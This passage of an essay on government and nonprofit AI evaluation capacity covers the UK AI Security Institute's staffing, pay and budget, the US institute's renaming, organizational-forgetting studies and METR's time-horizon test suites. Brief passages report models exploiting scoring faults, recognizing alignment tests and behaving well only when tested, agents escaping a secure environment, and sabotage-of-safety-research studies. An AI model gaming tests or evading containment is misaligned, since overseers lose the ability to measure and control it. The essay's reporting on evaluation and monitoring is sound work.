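An evaluator who leaves her job keeps her knowledge but can test far less, because her old employer still has the agreement that let her into unreleased models, the secure computers she ran them on, and the colleagues who caught her mistakes. Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for this kind of work in the autumn of 2023. The British institute has grown almost without interruption, while the American one has changed its name, director and purpose.

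### What the staff get from the institution

*Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a spring 2026 job advertisement from the British institute, lists what an organization supplies. The advertisement still used the name AI Safety Institute, although the institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The deputy director runs recruitment, personnel, finance and security engineering, and obtains buildings, computing and permission to use software. None of this is AI research, but a researcher inside government who lacked any one of these things would have to stop and get it.

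Management is also on the list. Someone has to decide which tests to spend the next month on and which to abandon. The advertised job is for someone who will stop work "that isn't landing" and who would rather leave a post empty than make a mediocre hire, which is also METR's policy.

The institute's legal authority is less clear. Its leaders advise ministers and deal with the intelligence agencies as colleagues, which no nonprofit can do on its own account. But it has tested companies' models by agreement. Nine leading AI companies agreed to government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In late 2024, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to give the institute a statutory basis. A year later, a member of the House of Lords still called its role advisory and asked whether it would get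 binding powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October 2026, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

Routines save an organization from working out the same thing twice. The institute tests models with automated sets of hundreds of questions, sessions in which specialists probe a model by hand, and trials that measure whether novices do better at a harmful task with a model's help. Each method needs settled rules, such as how many attempts a model gets and who may see the results. Ilott and Leung wrote that by its first anniversary the institute could run several testing exercises at once.

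An institute's capacity also includes its past evaluations. The AI Security Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and had evaluated more than 30 by the time it published its first report on trends in frontier AI. Testers can compare a new model's score with earlier results, and companies have some basis for predicting how the institute will treat their secrets. A new institute can hire experienced people, but it has to build this record itself.

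### One researcher in June 2023

The British institute began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly. The technology investor Ian Hogarth joined as chair in June. The science and technology department then employed about 1,500 civil servants, but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his doctorate in April to join.

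By 7 September, eleven weeks into its work, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a team with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. Combined years are an odd measure, since one professor with twenty years counts as much as ten people with two each, but Hogarth kept using it, so it at least shows the direction of change. A parliamentary answer from the taskforce period, republished by Parallel Parliament, gave a headcount of 14 researchers. In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth said that the research team had tripled and had 150 years of experience.

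The taskforce was temporary. On 2 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, the minister responsible wrote to a House of Lords committee about its move into "a more permanent structure", the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Three months later, the institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of 2024 (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*).

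| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Partner organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | |
| September 2023 | | over 50 years | 4 named |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | 150 years | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | over 20 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | | |
| June 2026 | over 100 | | |

Hogarth recalls that in July 2023 a possible recruit told him and Rajkumar that they might hire some good people, but probably never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as research director the following February, and Hogarth immediately used Irving's name, and those of three colleagues, to advertise for more staff. This is a small example of how good hires help attract others, although the first ones had to join without such colleagues to attract them.

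The institute published its first evaluation results in May 2024, from tests in April on publicly available models. That was thirteen months after the government announced the funding and, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), about eleven months after Hogarth's arrival. Ministers had something useful somewhat sooner. By February 2024, about eight months after Hogarth arrived, the institute had begun testing companies' models before release, though it shared little of what it found.

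The project had enough money in those months, and about as much political help as a new public body can expect. The prime minister wanted results to show at his summit. Hogarth's civil service director, Oliver Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

Part of the eleven months went on building tests, which took "thousands of hours" by the institute's account. If it took 10,000 hours, 23 people each working 1,600 hours a year could have done it in a little over three months, though adding staff mid-project would have slowed them somewhat, as Brooks found. The rest of the time presumably went on hiring, getting access to models, arranging computing and agreeing what the government was willing to publish. More researchers would not have shortened most of those tasks.

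### Paying researchers through the civil service

British law normally requires the civil service to fill posts by fair and open competition. The British institute wanted to hire people who expected to start about a week after applying. In 2024 it took the problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, which gives its account in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

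The law lets the commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The commission tried out "class approvals", which removed the need for a ruling on each candidate. The institute could hire a small number of people without open competition if the posts fell within set limits and the candidates went through technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported back on how it used the exemption, and the commission then enlarged the allowance. Other public bodies have since received similar approvals, so the next one with this problem may have a precedent to follow.

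The exemption gave the institute access to people for a fixed period. One 2024 advertisement from the AI Safety Institute was for a temporary post of 12 to 24 months, filled by loan or secondment (a spell on loan from another employer). Secondments are quick to arrange, but the institute has to replace people when they leave. If all 100 members of a technical staff left after two years, the institute would need to recruit 50 people a year to stay the same size. Extensions and permanent appointments make the real number lower.

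Pay needed its own workaround. A researcher at the institute gets a civil service salary and, on top, a technical allowance that roughly doubles it. AISI, as the institute calls itself in its job advertisements, lists these packages:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
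| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |

The top of that scale is more than the £117,800 ceiling for the deputy director who runs the institute's operations. The top salary is about $181,000 at the July 2026 exchange rate, a little over a third of the $503,000 that METR was offering at the top of its range. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce had called persuading leading researchers to join government its hardest challenge, and it blamed the prestige and learning that AI companies offered as well as the pay.

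Keeping staff is evidently still a concern at AISI. In mid-2026 it advertised a £44,620 job leading its work on pay and retention, which it called top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The advertisement gives no turnover rate, and the departures on public record are too few to calculate one. Growth continued after two of these departures. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, returned to his university work after six months helping to set up the taskforce. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024 after two years advising the department and its predecessor, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

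The current size of the AI Security Institute's staff is uncertain. The spring 2026 advertisement gives a figure of around 250, while *Director AISI*, the institute's June advertisement, gives approximately 200, of whom more than 100 are technical. One figure may include contractors or people on loan, or may have been rounded up, so the difference is not good evidence that the institute lost fifty people in two months.

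The British institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column that calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, enough for nearly two more years at the current rate of spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the increase, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed it after the Budget. The institute has awarded over £27 million of its money to more than 60 outside teams working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

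### A Saturday in July

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the institute published an evaluation of those abilities within about a week. It could do so because it had already done the part that takes the most work. One of its tests was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about twenty hours' work for a human expert by the institute's estimate. The institute had built this network earlier and used it to test previous models. A new institute with the same staff and access would first have had to build the network, check that a person could get through it, and run older models on it for comparison.

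Between 27 April and 5 May, the AI Security Institute also published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, research on whether models would sabotage safety research, a paper on flattery by chatbots, and news of a partnership with Microsoft. A small team could have completed perhaps one of the three pieces of research in that time.

The institute moved even faster in the summer. It carried out 122 test runs from Saturday 25 July to Tuesday 28 July 2026 and had reported on them by 5 August, eight days after the last run.

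The 122 runs may have needed only a handful of people, because software can repeat a working test with little human help. The number is better evidence of preparation than of staff size, since the organization must already have had working tests, spare computing capacity, access to the model, and someone with the authority to start that weekend. In 2023 and 2024, the same organization had needed eleven months to publish its first evaluation results.

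### Where the people and methods came from

A sceptic could take all this as an argument against preparing, because if a government can build an organization quickly, it has little reason to pay to keep one ready. In the spring of 2023 the British government had one frontier researcher. It spent some money, and a year later it had one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

By Hogarth's own measure, his 23 researchers had 168 years of frontier experience between them in early 2024, when the organization was about eight months old. Even if all 23 had been there from the first day, which they were not, they could have gained only about 15 of those years on the job, so at least nine-tenths of the experience came from elsewhere.

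Much of the early staff came from companies, including DeepMind and Microsoft. Jade Leung, later the institute's chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Others came from the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and from a research centre at Berkeley. Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford while directing research for the taskforce. Chris Summerfield, who joined with Irving, was an Oxford professor of neuroscience who had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up.

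The taskforce also borrowed some of its methods. In its first eleven weeks it signed up ARC Evals (later METR), which had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. Trail of Bits, a security company, brought experience in testing software for weaknesses. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of social effects. The prime minister's data science team supplied computing, and the AI companies had already promised access to their models. By February 2024 the institute was working with more than 20 organizations to build its tests. It built its own software for running evaluations, Inspect, and then gave it away.

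Britain paid to bring together people whom companies, universities and charities had spent a decade or more training. This was a real achievement, since those people had not been advising ministers before. But the sceptic is still partly right. Where the people already exist, a rich government with a determined leader can have a working evaluation body in eight to eleven months, much less time than it takes to train a researcher like Irving.

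Building a government institute like this would be harder to repeat several times. By November 2024 there were ten around the world, and an eleventh would be recruiting from much the same few hundred people. Spending eleven months building one also doesn't help anyone who needs an answer by next week, as ministers did in the summer of 2026.

### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same Bletchley summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency more than a century old, known for careful measurement and for working with industry without regulating it. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the institute's first director in February 2024. The institute published its first model evaluation, jointly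 with the British institute, in November 2024. This was about a year after its announcement, close to the British lead time, and it had far less money.

The American institute had a weaker foundation because Congress never passed a law establishing it, although members of both parties had introduced bills to do so. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Kelly left in early February.

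Later that month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two. The institute was barely a year old and nearly everyone there was a recent hire, so people in the field reasonably feared it would lose most of its team at once. Kelly's departure is on record, but press accounts of the plan do not show how many of the institute's own staff were dismissed. The institute was still operating in June.

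On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had for too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that this should no longer hold back American innovators. The center would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It would make voluntary agreements with companies and look for demonstrable risks, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden back doors, and resist foreign regulation of American technology that the government considered burdensome.

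Supporters of the change can fairly say that the most serious tests survived it, since evaluators checking whether a model could help make a weapon would measure much the same thing under Trump as under Biden. In the autumn of 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it had kept at least some of its testing capacity. Critics can reply that an agency told to champion an industry will find it awkward to publish bad news about that industry. Four months of continued work is too little evidence to settle the question, particularly when the bad news was about a foreign competitor.

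Britain also renamed its institute in 2025, with less upheaval. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in Munich on 14 February. In his letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The staff, leadership and testing programme carried on.

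In September 2026 the American center was still getting $10 million a year, according to Mint. The British institute's budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. METR alone raised about seven times the American center's annual funding in six months. At the British institute's cost per employee, $10 million would pay for about 23 people, roughly the size of the British technical team in February 2024. This estimate is rough because NIST can lend the center staff and buildings funded from other budgets, and the British total includes grants to outsiders.

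### Moving house

Britain's institute moved to the Cabinet Office in the summer of 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department, Raconteur reported. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how the civil service works, said the department had only just got through the disruption of being created, and argued that moving its responsibilities would cause more uncertainty and a loss of focus.

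That is a forecast from people who have watched many such moves, and nobody has yet shown that the institute lost staff or work because of this one. Its 122 test runs took place that same summer. Its leadership has been less settled. An interim director held the top post when it was advertised in June, and in September the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also advise a new AI taskforce on security.

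### How fast organizations forget

An organization can lose know-how while its name, budget and offices stay the same. Economists and management researchers have tried to measure this loss, mostly in factories, where an organization that knows less takes more hours to make the same product.

The best-known estimate comes from Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*. They studied the American shipyards that built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. For each yard and month they related output to the labour employed, the number of berths and a stock of experience. The stock followed a rule much like the equation in the first section:

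K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

Here q is the month's output and λ is the share of old experience that survives the month. Earlier studies of learning had in effect set λ to 1, counting a ship finished two years ago as much toward a yard's experience as one finished last week. The Liberty ship data fitted a much lower value, around 0.75. At that value, a yard that stopped building would lose a quarter of its experience in the first month and have about 3% left after a year.

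Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, followed a single product for longer, using the labour hours that went into the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Output reached about forty a year in 1973 and 1974, then fell to around ten later in the decade. The hours per aircraft rose, whereas on an ordinary learning curve they would have kept falling, only more slowly. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month. He allowed for experience carrying over incompletely to a later version of the aircraft, which was a partly different product.

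Thompson (2007) reexamined the shipyards with more complete data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found forgetting of roughly 4% to 6% a month, much slower than Argote and her colleagues had found.

The yearly rate is 1 minus the twelfth power of the share that survives each month, so Benkard's 4% a month becomes 1 − 0.96¹², or 39% a year.

| Study | Product | Loss per month | Loss per year |
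|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | about 25% | about 97% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | roughly 4–6% | roughly 40–50% |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliners | about 4% | about 39% |

The gap between the two shipyard studies is a reason to be wary of quoting either alone. Researchers cannot observe a shipyard's knowledge, so they infer forgetting when work slows by more than labour and equipment can explain. A steel shortage or a switch to another type of ship will therefore look like forgetting unless the data record it. The lower figures seem safer, partly because two studies of different industries produced similar figures.

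Even 39% a year is a high rate of loss, since buying early stopped being worthwhile at around 40% in the first section's invented example. Mothballing an institute and reviving it after an accident would therefore be a poor plan at these rates. An institute that keeps working would be better prepared. If it evaluated 16 models a year, as the British one did in its first, and lost experience at Benkard's rate, its stock of experience would level off at about 41 evaluations' worth (16 divided by 0.39). One idle year would reduce that to 25.

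Research institutes differ from shipyards, though, and some of the differences favour the institute. Much of an evaluator's method is in software that her successor can run, whereas a riveter's skill is lost when the riveter leaves. The British institute has so far only grown, while wartime yards hired and lost workers rapidly and Lockheed laid people off when orders fell. But an institute's productivity is harder to measure than a factory's. Forty aircraft may be nearly identical, but two evaluations may have little in common, and one that took more hours may simply have been more thorough.

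The institute's small size makes it vulnerable to departures. A yard with thousands of workers could lose any one of them with little effect, but an institute may have only two people who understand how its biological tests fit together. If both take jobs at a company in the same month, the institute loses most of its knowledge of that subject at once. An average annual turnover rate does not show this kind of loss.

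The shipbuilders also had an advantage that no evaluator has, because the Liberty ship's design changed little during the war. Any knowledge a yard retained from building one in 1942 was still useful in 1944.

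## Research tools: tests that models outgrow

An evaluator's tests go out of date much faster than a shipyard's skills did. In March 2025 METR published a suite of tasks, mostly in software. The best model that spring could complete tasks that take a human about an hour. On 8 May 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, passed too many of the tasks. Evaluators call this saturation, when models score so high on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them.

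The tasks are only one layer of an evaluator's tools, and the layers wear out at different rates:

- Computing and secure environments: the machines on which a model works, and the barriers that keep it away from the internet and other people's systems.
- Running software: the program that gives the model its task, lets it use tools, records what it does and collects the score.
- Tasks: the instructions, the files and the code that marks the result.
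- Human scores: the results of skilled people on the same tasks. A pass on some task means little until we know whether a professional needs six minutes or six hours for it.

### From a task to a time horizon

METR's suite measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

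In December 2023 METR offered outsiders a bounty for task ideas, detailed specifications and tested implementations. A usable task needs instructions that a stranger can follow and a result that software can mark. It must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complicated system does count if each repair reveals a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier faults. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) describes the first published suite, which had 170 tasks, 66 of them new and very short.

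METR then pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR asks them to work as fast as they can, and it paid extra for speed or success, according to a reader's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One eight-hour task was to speed up a Python program by moving its work onto a graphics processor.

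A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5, so one slow worker has less influence. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, even though someone giving up after ten hours suggests that the task may be long.

Next, METR runs the model six times on each task. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated.

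The last step turns passes and failures into a curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress), the fit is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. A model with h at five hours and an invented β of 0.6 would complete about 65% of tasks lasting two and a half hours and 35% of those lasting ten. Its 80% horizon would be about one hour.

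Critics object to the human scores in particular. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and says that the people METR timed were a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR concedes part of this. Its contractors are new to each task, so they probably take longer than an expert would in her own job, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on whose times set the standard.

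A uniform error in the human times would do little harm to comparisons between models. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the time a horizon takes to double would stay the same. Uneven errors do more harm. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models' horizons rose through much of the easier range in 2024, which may have made progress look faster than it was.

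### Thirty-one long tasks

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) announced a larger suite that January.

| | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

For the other 26 long tasks, METR relied on estimates. It also removed 15 of the original tasks and revised 53, so about 40% of the first suite needed removal or repair within ten months. Some instructions had confused people, some scoring code contained errors, and some tasks were too easy to pass by cheating.

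The new tasks made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A prediction of when a suite will fail, if based on a doubling time, therefore depends on the suite used to measure it.

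The January suite had too few tasks that the best models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

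At 16 hours, the midpoint of the curve falls in a range where METR has few tasks and has mostly estimated how long they would take a person. One broken task or one bad estimate can therefore move the result by hours.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that all this depends on an arbitrary choice of a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argued that METR would have plenty of room left on the same tasks if it required 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%, since Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours and could double twice before reaching 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, the tasks would be useful for another eight months.

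Time horizons are also harder to measure at higher standards of reliability. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task, measured in human time. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time on 32-hour tasks, and its horizon would be about five hours at 80% reliability and fourteen minutes at 99%. To measure 99% reliability, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. Evaluators need both standards, because the higher one suits a company deciding what to delegate, but an AI model that succeeds half the time can still do serious damage.

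Saturation also affects people who use a test's results without running it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of software economics, extrapolates the METR trend to tasks that take a person a year. It follows METR's rule of excluding every model with a time horizon above 16 hours, so its forecast doesn't use data from the strongest models.

### How long a suite lasts

A test suite's remaining life, L, follows from the current horizon H, the longest horizon C that the suite can measure reliably, and the horizon's doubling time D.

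L = D × log₂(C/H)

If models have a time horizon of one hour and the suite is reliable up to 16 hours, then C/H is 16, and models will outgrow the suite after their horizon doubles four times. Making the longest tasks ten times longer adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, if the suite has enough tasks of that length.

| Doubling time | Life from 1 hour to 16 hours | Extra life from tasks ten times longer |
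|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 89 days | 12 months | 10 months |

The formula's prediction is about right for METR's real suite. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of roughly one hour, to its results in April 2025 and posted the 16-hour notice thirteen months later.

Time spent building a suite comes out of its useful life. Suppose that evaluators start work when models have a one-hour horizon, aim for a 16-hour ceiling and take a year to finish. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will have reached eight hours by the launch, and the suite will be useful for only four more months. METR took fifteen months to get from its bounty to its first published suite. It could take that long because it started early. In December 2023 the best GPT-4 model had a horizon of under four minutes, which left about eight doublings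 before models reached 16 hours. A team starting from nothing today would have to build tasks for models two or three generations ahead, and would have no model capable of passing them to check them against.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted about fourteen months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, which lasted only about three months. Some of the early failures may therefore have occurred because of errors in the test.

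### Timing a task that takes a month

Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks that take people between 16 and 160 hours, with an average of 80. If each task needs three successful human attempts, and there is one equally long failure for every two successes, that is 4.5 attempts per task, or 135 in total. At 80 hours each, they would take 10,800 hours, or nearly seven person-years at 1,600 hours a year. At $150 an hour, they would cost about $1.6 million. Writing and checking the tasks would cost extra.

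METR could cover that cost with a little over 2% of the money it raised in the six months to August 2026, but it would have more trouble finding the people. It needs 135 stretches of skilled work, averaging two weeks each, from much the same sort of people it struggles to hire, and nobody can attempt the same task twice. To measure unaided human effort, they must also work without AI tools, which is getting harder to arrange. In February 2026, METR redesigned a separate experiment on programmers' productivity because the spread of AI use was distorting who took part.

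The next tenfold extension would cost ten times as much, about $16 million on the same assumptions, and keep the test useful for the same thirteen extra months. Its longest task would take one person 40 weeks. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it would double twice before that person finished. At that point, timing people on tasks is no longer a practical way to keep up with models, whatever the budget.

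Expert estimates of task length are much cheaper, but any error in them carries over to the result. If experts guess 40 hours for tasks that take 20, a model's horizon on those tasks will look twice as long as it is. With a doubling time of four months, that error equals four months of progress.

Evaluators can write fewer tasks themselves by borrowing existing ones. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced a test, funded by METR and developed by METR and Epoch AI, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The copy must produce the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees, so the original program provides the right answers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the test uses 25 programs, the hardest of which is estimated to take an unaided engineer weeks to months.

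Long tasks also take a long time to run. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a single MirrorCode run that cost $2,600. METR usually does six runs, which would cost $15,600 and take longer than a whole evaluation normally does, even if they ran in parallel.

### What METR measures now

METR had also tried comparing AI agents with people on cost instead of scoring agents pass or fail. Its "expenditure horizon", published in July 2026, is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that people spent roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, and gives horizons between $0 and $3,300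 for six AI models. A measure like this isn't limited by the length of the longest task in a test set, though the contest gets harder as competitors find the easy gains.

The larger revision came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They extended METR's measurements with more open-ended work and with tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged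 none of the designs useful.

A test can't show which of two models is better if both score zero, just as it can't if both get perfect scores. But an evaluation-design test that every model fails today will become informative when one succeeds, and it needs no harder tasks until then. It does need expert markers, because METR's researchers had to read the proposed evaluations themselves, whereas software can mark a coding task a thousand times overnight. Open-ended tests may therefore last longer than the old ones but need more hours from trained staff. Eleven people contributed to the November update, and METR had about 35 people in August. The update came out fifteen days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study that relied on access to the company.

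Companies can also count how often AI agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers keep supplying new tasks, so this measure can't saturate the way a fixed test suite does. But the tasks don't stay comparable over time. Researchers who see an agent improve will probably give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Outsiders also depend on the company for both the tasks and the scores.

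The tasks AI can complete reliably are much shorter in real work than in test suites. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmarks would predict task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who knows the project may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If that whole factor applied, a gap of three or four times would remain. The comparison is also uncertain because METR's suite is saturated, so Naam had no direct measurement and had to infer the METR figure from a different index of AI capability.

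### Can AI write the next suite?

If AI could write and check new tasks cheaply, a test's short lifetime would matter much less. The November zero on designing evaluations from scratch is discouraging, but that is the hardest version of the job, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a score could mislead. Writing another task to a pattern that a person has already tested is easier, and the November result doesn't show that models would fail at it. MirrorCode suggests a good pattern, in which the answer is hard to produce but easy to check, so a model could help prepare tasks that it can't solve.

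AI systems already do some of the checking. METR uses language models to flag runs in which another model may have exploited a fault in the scoring code, though people review the flagged runs before changing a score. For the speed contest, METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 how much human work had gone into each improvement and also interviewed two leading contributors. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain. If such estimates prove accurate on other work, they would remove some of the expense of timing people, but checking their accuracy requires timing enough real work.

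In November 2026 METR published a study in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests. Recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test may behave well only during the test, so the test can go out of date while its scores still look normal.

People also still need to judge whether work that passes a test is good enough to use. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. A model that writes both the tasks and the scoring code could easily produce thousands of tasks with the same flaw.

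### Inspect

For its January suite, METR switched from Vivaria, a program it had built in 2023, to Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. METR calls Inspect widely adopted.

Inspect standardizes the parts of an evaluation that don't depend on its subject. Test developers supply a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model works on them, and a scorer. Inspect runs the test on models from different companies and keeps logs in a common format. A chemist and a cybersecurity specialist can therefore use the same software, and a second organization can repeat a test without rebuilding it.

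The software that runs evaluations can outlast the tasks because only the tasks get easier as models improve. METR used Vivaria to evaluate both GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about five minutes on the first suite, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had one of nearly five hours. METR presumably gave Vivaria up because sharing a common tool is less work than maintaining its own. Adoption of shared software also builds on itself to some degree, since each test published for Inspect gives other organizations another reason to use it.

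When METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks under both programs to check that old and new scores were comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes under Vivaria and 59 under Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 and 270. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria, which suggests that they were sensitive to how each program prompted them and handled their tools. Without this comparison, readers could have attributed score differences caused by the software to the models.

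Inspect can become outdated even though it doesn't saturate. Companies change how outside software connects to their models, so somebody has to keep adapting Inspect, and that work depends heavily on one institute's budget. Others could take over because the code is open, but they would need programmers who understand it.

The secure environment becomes outdated faster than the running software, because a barrier that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. OpenAI's agents escaped their secure environment in July 2026. By September, METR was testing a monitor that checks each action an agent attempts during an evaluation and can block it. METR had also published a list of the remaining gaps.

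Some old results can't be updated, however good the software, because companies have withdrawn the models from public use. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the January suite. It left out some of the others because they had been far from the frontier or would have needed special adaptation, but it can't run the withdrawn models on the new tasks at all. It tested two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, just before they became unavailable.

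## Written knowledge: what a lost manufacturing process showed

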